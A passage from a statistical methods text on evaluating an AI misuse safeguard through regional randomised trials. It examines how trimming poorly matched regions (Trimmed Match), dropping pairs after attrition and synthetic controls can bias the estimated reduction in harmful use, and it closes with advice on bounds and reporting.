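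A small bias can remain even with equal effects, because the total dose depends on which regions the lottery picks. In the simulations described below, this bias was usually much smaller than the random error.

### How many pairs to drop, and how sure to be

The trim rate is the share of pairs dropped at each end. It should be high enough to remove bad matches without discarding too many good pairs. Chen and Au calculate a 50% confidence interval for each possible rate and use the rate with the narrowest interval. They chose the 50% level because it gave reliably small errors in simulations, whether region sizes were fairly similar or very unequal. Chen and colleagues recommend a maximum rate of 25% at each end, so that at least about half of the pairs remain, and a more cautious 10% when planning a trial.

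To build the interval, analysts test each candidate θ with the statistic

t(θ) = ē / [s / √(n − 2m − 1)]

where n is the number of pairs, m the number dropped at each end, and ē the average of the remaining residuals. To calculate s, they replace each dropped residual with the nearest one that stayed in, a step called winsorising. They then add up the squared deviations of all n values from their mean, divide by n − 2m and take the square root. The interval contains every θ for which t(θ) is no further from zero than the usual limit from a t distribution with n − 2m − 1 degrees of freedom.

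A company with six pairs has little room to trim. In the invented draw, n is 6 and m is 1, which leaves three degrees of freedom and a limit of 3.18 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 16% to 39%, although the estimate is only half a percentage point from the truth.

Analysts pick the trim rate that makes an interval look narrow, but the reported interval is calculated as if they had fixed the rate in advance, so it can be too short. With 50 pairs, Chen and Au found that coverage fell only slightly short, with nominal 90% intervals containing the true value between 86% and 92% of the time. The shortfall was larger in the *Supergeo Design* simulation by Chen and colleagues, which had 40 regions in 20 pairs. Trimming cut the error by about 40% but lowered the coverage of nominal 80% intervals from 76% to 70%.

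### Simulated gains

Chen and Au simulated trials with 50 pairs and equal effects, using three distributions of region sizes. Half-normal sizes are fairly even, log-normal sizes are more unequal, and half-Cauchy sizes are so unequal that a few regions dominate. They also varied how much extra advertising the treated regions got (the intensity), and repeated the draw 10,000 times in each case. The table gives the root-mean-square error without trimming and with a trim rate chosen from the data.

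| Region sizes | Low intensity: untrimmed | Trimmed | Medium: untrimmed | Trimmed | High: untrimmed | Trimmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Half-normal | 2.54 | 1.09 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Log-normal | 20.09 | 1.96 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Half-Cauchy | 10.26 | 5.20 | 4.49 | 1.27 | 2.20 | 0.36 |

Trimming helps most when sizes are very unequal. For half-Cauchy sizes at medium intensity, it cut the error from 4.49 to 1.27. The 90% interval excluded zero in 94% of those trials with trimming and in none without it. For half-normal sizes at medium or high intensity, trimming made the estimate slightly worse, because there were few bad pairs to remove.

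The low-intensity results are a poor guide to how much trimming would help in a safeguard rollout. The simulated control regions also had some advertising, so the difference in spending between the two groups could be close to zero, and dividing by it probably produced the largest errors. A safeguard that is off in the control regions avoids this problem because its total dose is always sizeable. The high-intensity columns therefore seem more relevant, and the gain in them ranges from none to a factor of six.

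These comparisons also make trimming look better than it is, because the untrimmed estimate does not use each region's baseline. Chen and Au list adjusting for such information as future work. In the invented example, if baselines are subtracted and levels drift by 10%, the typical error is about 8.5 points with all six pairs and 7.0 without A and B. Trimming would reduce the error by 1.5 points but exclude 54% of the company's incidents.

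Trimming both before and after the trial adds little to trimming once. With all 50 pairs in the 100-region simulation, Chen and colleagues found that Trimmed Match more than halved the error compared with not trimming at analysis. With fewer pairs, it made little difference, since the badly matched regions had already been trimmed before the trial. In the *Supergeo Design* tests on real data, trimming before or after the trial gave similar results, though trimming afterwards was generally more effective. Baseline data can show only that two regions were alike before the trial. If someone publishes a new jailbreak in one region's language during the trial, only the later results will show that its pair no longer matches.

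### Three advertising trials

Chen and Au also applied Trimmed Match to three real trials in the United States or Canada, each with 60 to 105 pairs. Trials A and B tested an improved advertising format. Trial C tested a new advertisement that ran only in the treated regions, so it is the closest of the three to a safeguard. To keep the advertisers anonymous, Chen and Au divided each trial's results by its trimmed estimate, which makes that estimate 1 in every trial.

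| Trial | Untrimmed estimate (interval) | Trimmed estimate (interval) | Trim rate at each end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2.79 (−1.26 to 5.69) | 1.00 (0.25 to 1.74) | 22% |
| B | 1.00 (0.81 to 1.12) | 1.00 (0.81 to 1.12) | 0% |
| C | 1.17 (0.14 to 2.18) | 1.00 (−0.22 to 1.94) | 2% |

In trial A, the method dropped about 44% of the pairs. The untrimmed estimate was 2.79 times the trimmed one, and trimming made the interval less than a quarter as wide. Chen and Au attribute the untrimmed result to outliers. That is plausible, but nobody knows the true effect, and the trimmed estimate is better only if the dropped pairs responded like the rest. Two other methods that limit the influence of outliers gave 0.84 and 1.09, but they also assume equal effects, so they don't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

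The method trimmed no pairs from trial B, even though its regions also differed greatly in size. Differences in sales were roughly proportional to differences in spending, so dropping pairs would not have made the estimate more precise. In trial C, a small amount of trimming slightly widened the reported interval and moved its lower end below zero, so an advertiser who trimmed would no longer have had a significant result.

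Chen and Au tested whether the residuals in each trial were symmetric around zero, as equal effects imply. They found no sign of asymmetry, with p-values of 0.66, 0.55 and 0.85. This is weak support for equal effects, because the method had already chosen the estimate that centres the remaining residuals on zero. They also caution that the p-values may be inaccurate because the test had to use the estimated effect in place of the true one.

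Google's *Conversion Lift based on geography experiment*, an undated presentation for advertisers, recommends trimming both before the draw, by filtering out poorly matched regions, and afterwards, with Trimmed Match. It tells advertisers that Trimmed Match assumes equal effects. Google's newer toolkit uses other methods. Jiao and colleagues list three ways of predicting what the treated regions would have done without the advertising, none of which is Trimmed Match. According to Google's *Design Module*, the toolkit automatically removes only regions with no recorded response. Google's *FAQs* warn that excluding other regions by hand, without a business reason or an outlier to justify it, leaves fewer regions for the draw and may make the predictions worse.

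## When trimming biases the estimated reduction

Trimming did not bias the estimate in the last examples because the safeguard cut harmful use by 20% in every region. In the invented service as first described, it cuts harmful use by 10% in A and B and by 30% in the other ten regions, which makes the overall reduction 19.1%. A and B are also the only badly matched pair, so an analyst who trims the worst match removes the two regions where the safeguard reduces harmful use least.

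### The bias from leaving regions out

Let w be the excluded regions' share of all the incidents there would be without the safeguard. The overall reduction R is a weighted average of the reduction in the kept regions and the reduction in the excluded ones:

R = (1 − w) × R_kept + w × R_excluded

A trial in the kept regions estimates R_kept. On average, it therefore misses the overall reduction by

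bias = R_kept − R = w × (R_kept − R_excluded)

Regions A and B have 7,000 of the 12,870 incidents, so w is 54.4%. Multiplying w by the 20-point difference in effect gives a bias of 10.9 points. The estimate from the other five pairs averages 30.0% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and every possible draw gives an estimate between 28% and 32%.

The company can calculate w from its baseline data, but it learns nothing about R_excluded from a trial that leaves out the excluded regions. Badly matched regions are often large, so w is often large too. In the last section's simulated market of 100 regions, the ten largest had about 36% of the market. If the safeguard's effect in those ten differed by 10 points from its effect elsewhere, leaving them out would shift the estimate by about 3.6 points.

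Trimming can still give a smaller error on average. The five-pair estimate has a root-mean-square error of 10.9 points, nearly all of it bias. Keeping all six pairs without subtracting baselines gives an unbiased estimate with an error of 14.8 points. But if the company repeats the trial with a new draw and averages the two results, the error of the untrimmed estimate falls to 10.5 points, while that of the trimmed estimate stays at 10.9.

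It also disappears if analysts subtract each region's baseline. When levels drift by 10%, the error is 8.4 points with all six pairs and 12.9 points without A and B. Under those conditions, trimming the pair reduces the error only if the safeguard's effect in A and B is within about 8 or 9 points of its effect elsewhere.

Confidence intervals do not reveal the bias. Suppose the lottery assigns the safeguard to C, F, H, I and L. The interval based on the draw runs from the smallest cut in any pair to the largest, which is 28.6% to 31.4%. Its confidence level is about 94%, the highest that five pairs allow, yet the true reduction of 19.1% is far outside it. The interval based on the ordinary standard error, about 12% to 48%, contains the true reduction only because its formula counts differences in size between pairs as noise.

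### When a strong effect looks like a bad match

Trimming before the draw causes no bias if the excluded regions respond like the rest. Trimming after the trial is riskier because the results determine which pairs the analysts drop.

Suppose five pairs of regions match perfectly, with 1,000 incidents in every region before any effect of the safeguard. The safeguard would cut harmful use by 10% in both regions of four pairs and by 60% in both regions of the fifth, so the overall reduction is 20%. Without trimming, the estimate is exactly 20% whichever region in each pair gets the safeguard.

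Now suppose the analysts use Trimmed Match and drop the pairs with the highest and lowest residuals. At a candidate cut of 20%, the residual is −100 in each of the first four pairs and 400 in the fifth. The method drops one of the first four pairs and the fifth, whose residual is large because the safeguard had a strong effect there, not because the regions were badly matched. The remaining three average −100, so 20% appears too high. The average reaches zero at 10%, so the estimate is half the true reduction.

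The three remaining pairs all give the same estimate, so the confidence interval has zero width. The usual rule for choosing how much to trim would favour this result, because it selects the trim rate with the narrowest interval.

The bias formula still applies. The two dropped pairs have 40% of the incidents and an average cut of 35%, compared with 10% in the kept pairs, so the bias is 0.4 × (10% − 35%) = −10 percentage points. But here the size of the effect caused the exclusion, so the bias arises even though the effect is unrelated to a region's size or how well it matches.

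Writing out the residual shows why. If cₖ is the cut in the treated region of pair k, the residual is

eₖ(θ) = Aₖ × [Yₖ₁(0) − Yₖ₂(0)] + (cₖ − θ) × Xₖ

As before, Aₖ is the result of the coin toss (1 or −1), the term in square brackets is the gap the two regions would have without the safeguard, and Xₖ is the treated region's baseline incidents. A different coin toss reverses the sign of the gap but not the sign of the other part, which reflects how far the safeguard's effect in the treated region is from θ.

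That part grows with the size of the region. A region with 4,000 incidents and a cut 5 percentage points from θ adds 200 to the residual, as much as a region with 500 incidents and a cut 40 percentage points from θ. Trimming after the trial therefore tends to remove large regions even if they match well.

This bias arises only when the reductions differ in a lopsided way. If the five reductions were 0%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%, the method would drop the two extremes and correctly estimate the average as 20%. A filter that works poorly in most languages and very well in one would produce lopsided differences.

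In the twelve-region example, trimming after the draw gives much the same result as trimming before it. If regions A, C, F, H, I and L get the safeguard, the method drops pairs A–B and E–F and estimates a 29.5% reduction.

### How the bias arises in advertising trials

In *Supergeo Design*, Chen and colleagues split the error in an estimate of advertising's effect into three parts. They assume that the advertiser raises its spending by the same proportion in every treated area, and that some areas return more sales per dollar than others.

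One part of the error is the difference in sales that the treated and control areas would have had without any advertising. Random assignment determines its sign, so it averages zero, and trimming poorly matched areas makes it smaller. Another part arises because the advertising that already runs everywhere may be more effective in one group of areas than in the other. This part also averages zero, with or without trimming.

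The remaining part depends on where the extra money goes. Most of it goes to areas with above-average returns in some draws and below-average returns in others. These errors approximately cancel over all draws if every area takes part, but they may not if some areas are excluded.

In the invented example, the reduction in A and B is 9.1 points below the overall reduction, so across their 7,000 incidents the safeguard prevented 639 fewer than it would have at the overall rate. The reduction in the other ten regions is 10.9 points above the overall reduction, so across their 5,870 incidents it prevented 639 more. These differences cancel when all twelve regions are included. Trimming A and B leaves only the surplus of 639, which divided by 5,870 gives the bias of 10.9 points.

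A safeguard that is off in all control regions has no equivalent of the existing advertising, so only the mismatch and the mix of treated regions matter. Chen and colleagues expect the mismatch to be the largest error in online advertising, where spending is often small compared with revenue. This may not hold for a safeguard, because if it prevents 10% of incidents in some regions and 30% in others, the differences in effect can easily be larger than the mismatches.

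### Tests with unequal effects

Chen and colleagues measured the bias on the two advertising datasets described earlier. In one test, they set each area's return on advertising to 1 plus an amount proportional to its sales. For an area with average sales, that amount was 0.2 in the first dataset and 0.07 in the second, so an area with ten times the average sales had a return of 3 in the first and 1.7 in the second. In another test, they set the return to 1 plus a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25, unrelated to sales.

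The table gives the root-mean-square error over 10,000 draws, with the size of the bias in brackets.

| Design | Tied to size, first dataset | Tied to size, second dataset | Random, first dataset | Random, second dataset |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairs, all kept | 1.01 (0.040) | 2.17 (0.140) | 0.96 (0.032) | 2.04 (0.119) |
| Pairs, trimmed | 0.58 (0.429) | 0.65 (0.507) | 0.32 (0.002) | 0.43 (0.057) |
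| Groups, all kept | 0.38 (0.003) | 0.47 (0.004) | 0.41 (0.001) | 0.29 (0.006) |
| Groups, trimmed | 0.54 (0.442) | 0.52 (0.420) | 0.32 (0.012) | 0.41 (0.025) |

When returns were tied to size, bias accounted for more than half of the trimmed pairs' mean squared error. Trimming still reduced the total error for pairs, because the untrimmed pairs matched so badly that their random error was larger than the bias. But trimming grouped areas, which already matched well, added a bias of more than 0.4 and raised the total error in both datasets.

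When returns varied at random, trimming added little bias because, as Chen and colleagues explain, the trimmed areas were then a random selection with respect to returns. This result is more reassuring about trimming before the draw than after it. The random amounts were small and as likely to be positive as negative, so any strong effects trimmed as bad matches would largely have offset one another. A test with a few exceptionally responsive areas, like the fifth pair above, would have been harder to pass.

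Chen and colleagues linked advertising returns to region size because advertising may work better in densely populated areas, though they note that this may not be true everywhere. Whether trimming biases a safeguard trial depends on whether the safeguard's effect also varies with region size.

### The defence of trimming

Although Trimmed Match assumes equal effects, Chen and Au argue that its estimate can still be reliable if effects differ moderately. They simulated trials with 50 pairs of regions. Half the regions had an effect below a central value, and the other half had an effect above it by the same percentage, which ranged from 0 to 100%. At 100%, half the regions had no effect and the rest had twice the central effect.

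Trimming did slightly worse than not trimming when region sizes were fairly even, but much better when they were very unequal. Chen and Au conclude that the estimate remained useful even at 100%.

However, the way they arranged the effects kept the bias small. They ranked the regions by size, alternated weak and strong effects down the list, and then paired neighbours, so every pair had one region with a weak effect and one with a strong effect. Dropping any pair removed one of each, so the kept and excluded regions had nearly the same average effect. According to the formula, the bias therefore had to be close to zero.

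The same arrangement would nearly eliminate the bias in the twelve invented regions. Suppose the safeguard cuts harmful use by 10% in the first region of each pair and by 30% in the second. The overall reduction is then 19.2%, almost the same as before. Leaving out A and B now gives 19.9%, a bias of 0.7 percentage points instead of 10.9.

The simulation therefore supports trimming when effects differ within pairs, but provides little evidence about trimming when effects differ between pairs. Effects are likely to differ between pairs in a carefully designed safeguard trial. If analysts match regions on language or on how practised their users are, the two regions in a pair will tend to respond alike, while responses will vary from pair to pair.

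### What a symmetry test can detect

Chen and Au ran symmetry tests on their three real advertising trials and got p-values of 0.55 or more. They conclude only that the data are "not incompatible" with equal effects.

They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the residuals by size, ignoring their signs, and then checks whether the positive ones have a larger or smaller share of the high ranks than chance would explain. Equal effects make the residuals symmetric, but very unequal effects can too. If a safeguard cuts harmful use by 10% in half of the pairs and 30% in the other half, and the pairs are equally large and perfectly matched, then half of the residuals are negative and half are positive, all of the same size, and the test would not detect the unequal effects however many pairs there were.

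The test can detect lopsided differences, but often only if many pairs are affected. Suppose a trial has 60 equally large pairs, about as many as the smallest of the three advertising trials, and the safeguard cuts harmful use by 10% in 54 of them and by 60% in the other six. The overall reduction is 15%. If those six pairs have the largest residuals, trimming six pairs from each end lowers the estimate to about 10%, which is a third too low. Even with residuals centred on the 10% cut, the test would detect the asymmetry at the 5% level only about a fifth of the time.

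The test is almost useless with six pairs. In the draw that gave 29.5% for the twelve invented regions, the test's p-value is 0.84, even though the estimate is 10.4 points too high. A company could report that p-value as evidence that trimming was safe.

### Whether safeguards work equally well everywhere

No regional trial has been published, so nobody has directly measured how much a safeguard's effect varies between markets, but indirect evidence suggests that it does vary. A filter can block only the requests its classifier catches, and classifiers work better in some languages than in others. If the filter cut harmful use by 15% in the language of A and B and by 30% elsewhere, leaving out that pair would bias the estimate by 8.2 points.

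Measures that do not depend on a classifier can also work unequally, as the police actions that barely affected denial-of-service attacks on France did.

The direction of the bias is hard to guess. The largest markets may have the most practised evaders, as in the invented example, and trimming those markets would make the safeguard look too effective. But developers may test their safeguards most thoroughly in the languages of their largest markets, so the safeguard would work best there and trimming would make it look less effective than it is.

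A region without a good match is unusual in some way, such as its size, growth or seasonal pattern. Assuming that it responds to the safeguard like the others is therefore riskier than assuming the same of a region chosen at random. The same caution applies to advertising, where, according to Shaw, large-scale systems for regional trials often use "blackout" rules to exclude problematic markets.

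### When a trial loses one region of a pair

A trial can also lose regions by accident. For example, a new law may require the safeguard in a control region, or a fault may destroy the incident count in a treated one. Statisticians disagree about whether analysts should then also drop the other region in the pair. This dispute is relevant to trimming because both concern which regions an estimate describes once some are missing.

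When a region is lost, Imai and colleagues recommend dropping its partner too. They argue that this preserves the benefits of randomisation among the remaining pairs, whatever caused the loss. The estimate then describes only those pairs. They also warn against giving badly matched pairs less weight, but that warning concerns estimates meant to describe all the regions.

Fukumoto (2021), in *Nonignorable Attrition in Pairwise Randomized Experiments*, agrees with the recommendation but shows that dropping whole pairs can bias the estimate for the full set. The estimate for the pairs that remain complete is unbiased only if the random assignment doesn't affect which pairs those are.

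Suppose the filter disrupts a public service in region A, and the company has to withdraw A whenever A is treated. If the company then drops B too, the pair remains in the trial only when B is treated. In those draws, the crude estimate for the pair is 2,600 incidents prevented instead of the true 700. The estimated reduction averages 33.9% when the pair stays in and 30.0% when it drops out, both far above 19.1%. The estimate is also too high, on average, for the ten regions that always stay in.

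Fukumoto still prefers dropping the partner to keeping it. If analysts keep leftover regions, the treated and control groups may contain different kinds of regions, and the difference in their outcomes may not be the treatment's effect on anyone. He also shows that dropping the partner can make the estimate more precise, even though it uses less data.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Analysis of Matched-Pair and Stratified Experiments*, recommend nearly the opposite. They find little support for the claim that dropping the partners of regions that leave the study protects the estimate of the average effect. If regions leave at different rates for reasons related to the characteristics used for matching, dropping their partners can increase the bias.

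For example, suppose a large trial has regions of equal size. The safeguard cuts harmful use by 10% in half of them and by 30% in the other half, so the average reduction is 20%. Each region is paired with another that has the same effect. Half of the weak-effect regions then drop out at random, whether treated or not, and none of the others do. Keeping the regions whose partners dropped out gives an estimate of 23.3%, because half of the weak-effect regions remain. Removing those regions as well gives 26%, because only a quarter of the weak-effect pairs are still complete.

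Dropping partners works better if the treatment influences which regions drop out. Suppose the weak-effect regions stay in the trial only when treated. No weak-effect pair is complete, so dropping partners gives 30%, the correct reduction for the other regions. If analysts keep the leftover regions, they compare treated regions of both kinds with control regions that exclude the weak-effect kind. Bai and colleagues conclude that without further assumptions, neither method is always less biased. They recommend keeping the leftover regions in the main analysis, unless the analysts want the weighted average that dropping partners produces.

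The choice can matter even when few data are missing. Bai and colleagues reanalysed a trial of insurance for 2,961 small-business clients in Egypt. On average, only 1.4% of the data were missing, but keeping the leftover clients changed the estimates by an average of 13.8%. The estimated effect on profits went from −59.7 to −38.6, though only 2.1% of the profit data were missing. The original analysis had used a regression with a separate intercept for each pair, which has the same effect as dropping the leftover clients. A company that uses such a regression will likewise drop its leftover regions, perhaps without noticing.

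A well-known handbook advises researchers who expect to lose units to randomise within groups of at least four instead of pairs. Bai and colleagues find no compelling evidence that larger groups solve the problem.

In *Don't Drop the Singletons*, Heß and Schmidt (2026) propose estimating the effect separately from the complete pairs and from the units left without a partner, then combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one. The method requires that losses be unrelated to the treatment or the outcomes. If a tenth of all regions drop out independently, dropping their partners too would increase the loss to 19% of regions, whereas this method keeps those partners in the analysis.

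Adding the leftover regions in this way helps little when pairs match well. According to the formulas that Heß and Schmidt derive, if a tenth of regions are missing and the correlation between the two regions of a pair is 0.9, it lowers the variance by only about 1% compared with using the complete pairs alone. With a correlation of 0.5, it lowers the variance by about 5%. Comparing all the treated regions with all the control regions, ignoring the pairs, would raise the variance by about 70% at a correlation of 0.9.

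Trimming does not meet Heß and Schmidt's condition, because analysts trim regions for their size or their results. Trimming before the draw meets Fukumoto's condition for an unbiased estimate of the effect in the remaining pairs, since the coin toss cannot change which pairs remain. Trimming after the trial does not meet it, because the coin toss then affects which regions the estimate describes. In the draw that gave 29.5%, F received the safeguard, and the method dropped A–B and E–F. If E had received it instead, the method would have kept E–F and dropped G–H.

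## Deciding what to do with a poorly matched region and reporting it

A company that finds no good match for region A can adjust for A's baseline, group smaller regions to balance it, weight the control regions so that together they resemble it, or exclude it. With baseline adjustment or grouping, random assignment keeps the estimate right on average even if harmful use in A changes for reasons specific to that region. Weighting can be more precise, but it may bias the estimate. Excluding A gives a precise estimate, but the company can then make claims only about the remaining regions.

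### Adjusting or grouping

Adjusting for baselines, by subtraction or by comparing growth rates, is the natural first choice because it leaves the pairs as they are. It does not help if incidents in a large region change for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. For example, if a new jailbreak spreads in A's language and raises incidents there by 10%, it adds 400 incidents. This lowers the estimated reduction by 6.2 percentage points if A has the safeguard and raises it by the same amount if A doesn't.

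Grouping has the same weakness, and it also leaves fewer sets for the lottery-based test. A company with twelve regions should therefore usually adjust instead, while one with fifty has enough regions to group.

### Weighting the control regions

Empirical calibration weights the control regions so that their weighted average matches the average of the treated regions throughout the baseline period. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. Of the weights that achieve this match, the method picks the most equal, because an average that relies on a few regions is noisier. Analysts then apply the same weights to the trial period to estimate what would have happened without the treatment. Wang, Miao and Sun (2019), in *A Python Library for Empirical Calibration*, recommend this method for advertising trials in which a market such as New York City is too large to pair.

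A synthetic control does much the same for a single treated region, but it is built to fit as closely as possible and often puts all the weight on a few regions. In this separate invented example, each region's incidents are set to 100 in the first month.

| Region (invented) | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Trial month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Treated region | 100 | 115 | 135 | 135 |
| Control X | 100 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
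| Control Y | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| One quarter X, three quarters Y | 100 | 115 | 135 | 150 |

The mix matches the treated region exactly in all three baseline months and reaches 150 in the trial month, so the estimated cut is 10%. A plain average of X and Y would reach 140 and give an estimate of 3.6%.

Both methods assume that a mix that matched before the trial would have kept matching without the safeguard. Wang and colleagues ran a standard simulation in which the treatment had no effect. Without weights, the estimate was off by 20.2 on average. Weights that balanced the true causes of the outcome removed nearly all of that error, but weights that balanced only distorted versions of those causes left an error of −4.5. In a safeguard trial, weights based on total incidents can hide differences in the type of misuse, and so can grouping.

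Abadie (2021) warns in *Using Synthetic Controls* that a close match is less convincing when the baseline is short. With three baseline months and many control regions, some mix of controls will fit almost any treated region by chance. Abadie illustrates two checks with a study of how German reunification in 1990 affected West Germany's income. In the first, the analysts reran the analysis as if reunification had happened in 1980. The mix of other countries still tracked West Germany until about 1990, when a gap appeared. In the second, they removed the contributing countries one at a time and found that the result did not depend on any one of them.

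These methods estimate the cut in the treated regions only. For the twelve invented regions this makes little difference, because the lottery always treats either A or B. The true cut in the treated regions is between 18.4% and 19.9% in every possible draw, close to the overall 19.1%. If the company treated A alone, even a perfect synthetic control would give A's own cut of 10%.

Some designs choose the treated regions and the weights together, without randomising. Abadie and Zhao (2021), in *Synthetic Controls for Experimental Design*, look for treated and control regions whose weighted averages each resemble the whole market. They argue that a researcher who gets only one draw gains little from knowing that errors would cancel over many draws. *Synthetic Design* (2021), according to Abadie and Zhao, instead targets the effect in whichever treated units are easy to reproduce. It can therefore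 narrow the population much as trimming does. Google's *A Time-Based Regression Matched Markets Approach for Designing Geo Experiments* (2018) also gives up randomisation when some regions are markedly different from the rest, and its estimates depend on a model of how the regions move together. All three suit a company that wants the answer for itself, but a regulator has more reason to distrust a trial in which the company chose which regions got the safeguard first.

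### A market too large to balance

Suppose A had 12,000 incidents a month instead of 4,000. The other eleven regions together have only 8,870, so even grouping all of them would leave a gap of 3,130. A single coin toss would also decide the assignment of every region. Campbell, Piaggio and colleagues advise against trials with one group per arm in *Consort 2010 statement*, a guideline for reporting trials that randomise whole groups, because researchers can't separate the effect of the treatment from the peculiarities of the group. They cite a recommended minimum of four groups per arm.

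Weighting raw counts fails too, because an average of smaller regions can never reach 12,000. Analysts can use incidents per user or growth rates instead, as Abadie suggests, though changes are noisier than levels. A may still be extreme on these measures. In the table above, if the treated region had risen to 130 and 160 in months 2 and 3, no mix of X and Y could have matched it. The software from Wang and colleagues will then find the nearest inexact match, which may still be a poor one. Abadie advises against using an ordinary synthetic control when no combination comes close.

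Even with a perfect comparison, the lottery could make A a control region. Nobody would then observe the safeguard at work there during the trial, although A has more than half of all incidents. The company could divide A into several regions if it contains borders that few users cross. Otherwise it is more honest to leave A out of the lottery and study it separately.

### Excluding regions and narrowing the claim

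Statisticians have debated this choice mostly in studies without randomisation, where some kinds of people almost always get a treatment and others almost never do. *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) works out which part of a sample gives the most precise estimate. An earlier version, *Moving the Goalposts* (2006), applies the method to data on a job-training programme, where dropping 2,363 of 2,675 observations lowered the variance by a factor of about 160,000.

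Crump and colleagues admit that they have no particular interest in the people who remain. They defend the change by arguing that a reliable answer about some people can be worth more than a very uncertain answer about everyone. It may also be enough when the question is whether a treatment helps or harms anybody. By that argument, a company can use a trial in ten regions to learn whether its filter has any effect, but not how much harm the filter prevents across the service.

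Their rule of thumb is to drop people whose chance of treatment, given their measured characteristics, is below 10% or above 90%. A lottery within pairs gives every region a 50% chance, so the rule would keep both A and B. They also select the sample without looking at outcomes, so that the results cannot influence who stays in, and this principle applies here unchanged.

*Nonparametric tests for treatment effect heterogeneity in observational studies* (2021) describes the usual preference for a reliable estimate for part of the population over an imprecise or extrapolated one for all of it. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) object that this part may not represent the population policymakers care about. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap* (2026) makes a similar case. If policy has already fixed the population, poor overlap makes the effect harder to estimate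 but does not by itself justify answering a different question. This applies to a company that will switch the safeguard on everywhere.

The practical case for trimming is also weaker in a randomised trial. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compares non-randomised estimates with an experiment. Without trimming, every non-randomised method gave a somewhat inflated effect, because it compared users who differed before the release. The trimming rule, from Crump and colleagues, removed 32% of the non-randomised sample. Random assignment removes that bias on average, so the only benefit of trimming a randomised trial is greater precision.

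### Bounding the overall reduction

After excluding A and B, the company can still say something about the whole service. The kept regions have 45.6% of baseline incidents and show a 30% cut, so

R = 0.456 × 30% + 0.544 × R_excluded

The overall reduction is 13.7% if the safeguard does nothing in A and B, and 68.1% if it prevents every incident there. This range is 54.4 points wide because the excluded regions account for 54.4% of incidents. Excluding regions with 5% of incidents would leave a range five points wide.

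Even a wide range can be enough to make a decision. If the safeguard is worth using when it reduces harmful use by at least 10% overall, the company only needs to know that it does not make things worse in A and B. If the threshold is 15%, the cut in A and B has to be at least 2.4%, and the company can ask whether anyone seriously doubts a cut of that size. Other evidence may narrow the range. If the company can justify assuming a cut between 5% and 40% in A and B, perhaps from tests in their language, the overall reduction is between 16.4% and 35.4%.

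The lower bound of 13.7% assumes that the safeguard cannot increase harmful use, but it might, for example if refusals provoke practised users into sharing better jailbreaks. Harmful use can fall by at most 100% but can rise by any amount, so without this assumption the lower bound has no natural limit. If the company allows for a rise of up to 20% in A and B, the lower bound falls to 2.8%. A rise of just over 25% in A and B would cancel out the whole reduction in the other ten regions.

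These bounds treat the 30% as exact. If the interval for the kept regions runs from 28.6% to 31.4%, the range for the whole service widens to between 13.0% and 68.7%. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) develops a related method for non-randomised studies. The method splits the average effect into two parts and quantifies the uncertainty where treated and control groups barely overlap.

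### Checking whether exclusion matters

The first check is to compare the kept and dropped regions on size, language and type of misuse. The ten kept regions average 587 incidents a month, and the dropped regions, A and B, average 3,500. Suppose also that 35% of users in A and B rephrase their requests after an existing filter refuses them, compared with 15% elsewhere. That difference is a good reason to expect a smaller cut in A and B.

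Looking for a pattern among the kept regions is less useful. All ten have a 30% cut, whether they have 245 incidents or 1,000, so an analyst might conclude that size makes no difference and predict 30% for A and B too.

If the poorly matched pair took part in the trial, analysts can also plot the estimate against the trim rate. *A Simple Adjustment for Bandwidth Snooping* (2014) provides confidence bands that remain valid when readers look at every amount of trimming and choose the one they prefer. The bands are meant for large samples of independent individuals, so analysts of a trial with six pairs can use the plot but not the bands. The table shows the values they would plot if the lottery gave the safeguard to A, C, F, H, I and L.

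| Pairs dropped at each end (invented) | Estimate from trial counts only | Estimate with baselines subtracted |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| 1 | 29.5% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The jump in the middle column is hard to interpret. A and B match so badly that a uniform cut of 20% would also produce a jump with the same draw, from 5.6% to 19.5%. Subtracting baselines removes the mismatch. A uniform cut would give 20% in every row of the right-hand column, so the rise there from 18.5% to 30% points to unequal effects.

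In real data, A and B also change on their own. If levels drift by 10%, the estimate for that pair alone would typically be off by about 12.5 points in this draw, so a 20-point difference from the other pairs could be due to chance. A flat line would be equally weak evidence that effects are equal.

The most informative check is a mock trial, which adds invented effects to the dry run on held-back weeks. Analysts reduce the counts in the simulated treated regions by amounts they choose, run the whole planned analysis, including the rule for dropping regions, and compare the average estimate with the true overall reduction. The reductions have to differ between regions, as in the table. The version that Chen and colleagues recommend for advertising trials gives every region the same effect, so it cannot detect the bias from dropping regions.

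| Cuts added (invented) | True overall reduction | Average estimate without A and B | Bias in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% everywhere | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| 10% in A and B, 30% elsewhere | 19.1% | 30.0% | +10.9 |
| 30% in A and B, 10% elsewhere | 20.9% | 10.0% | −10.9 |
| 60% in G and H, 20% elsewhere | 23.1% | 26.9% | +3.7 |

A mock trial shows how much the effects would have to differ between regions before excluding the poorly matched region caused more error than keeping it. It cannot show which pattern of effects is true, but the company can judge whether differences that large are plausible.

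### What to report

Medical journals already have rules for much of this. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, ask researchers to define who is in each analysis, explain exclusions after randomisation and separate planned analyses from later ones. For trials that randomise whole groups, they refer readers to the existing guideline from Campbell and colleagues, who ask for the number of groups assigned, treated and analysed in each arm. Campbell and colleagues cite a review of 106 such trials in children, in which 55% of the flow diagrams left out some of the numbers. *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* describes a separate extension for staged rollouts.

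The 2025 checklist does not ask what share of the outcome the excluded groups account for. "Two of twelve regions excluded" sounds minor, even when those two have 54% of the incidents. A company that drops regions should therefore report:

- the rule for dropping them, when the company fixed it, and any later change
- which regions it dropped, why, and their share of baseline incidents
- the estimates with and without those regions, or bounds if they never entered the lottery
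- the regions that the claim covers

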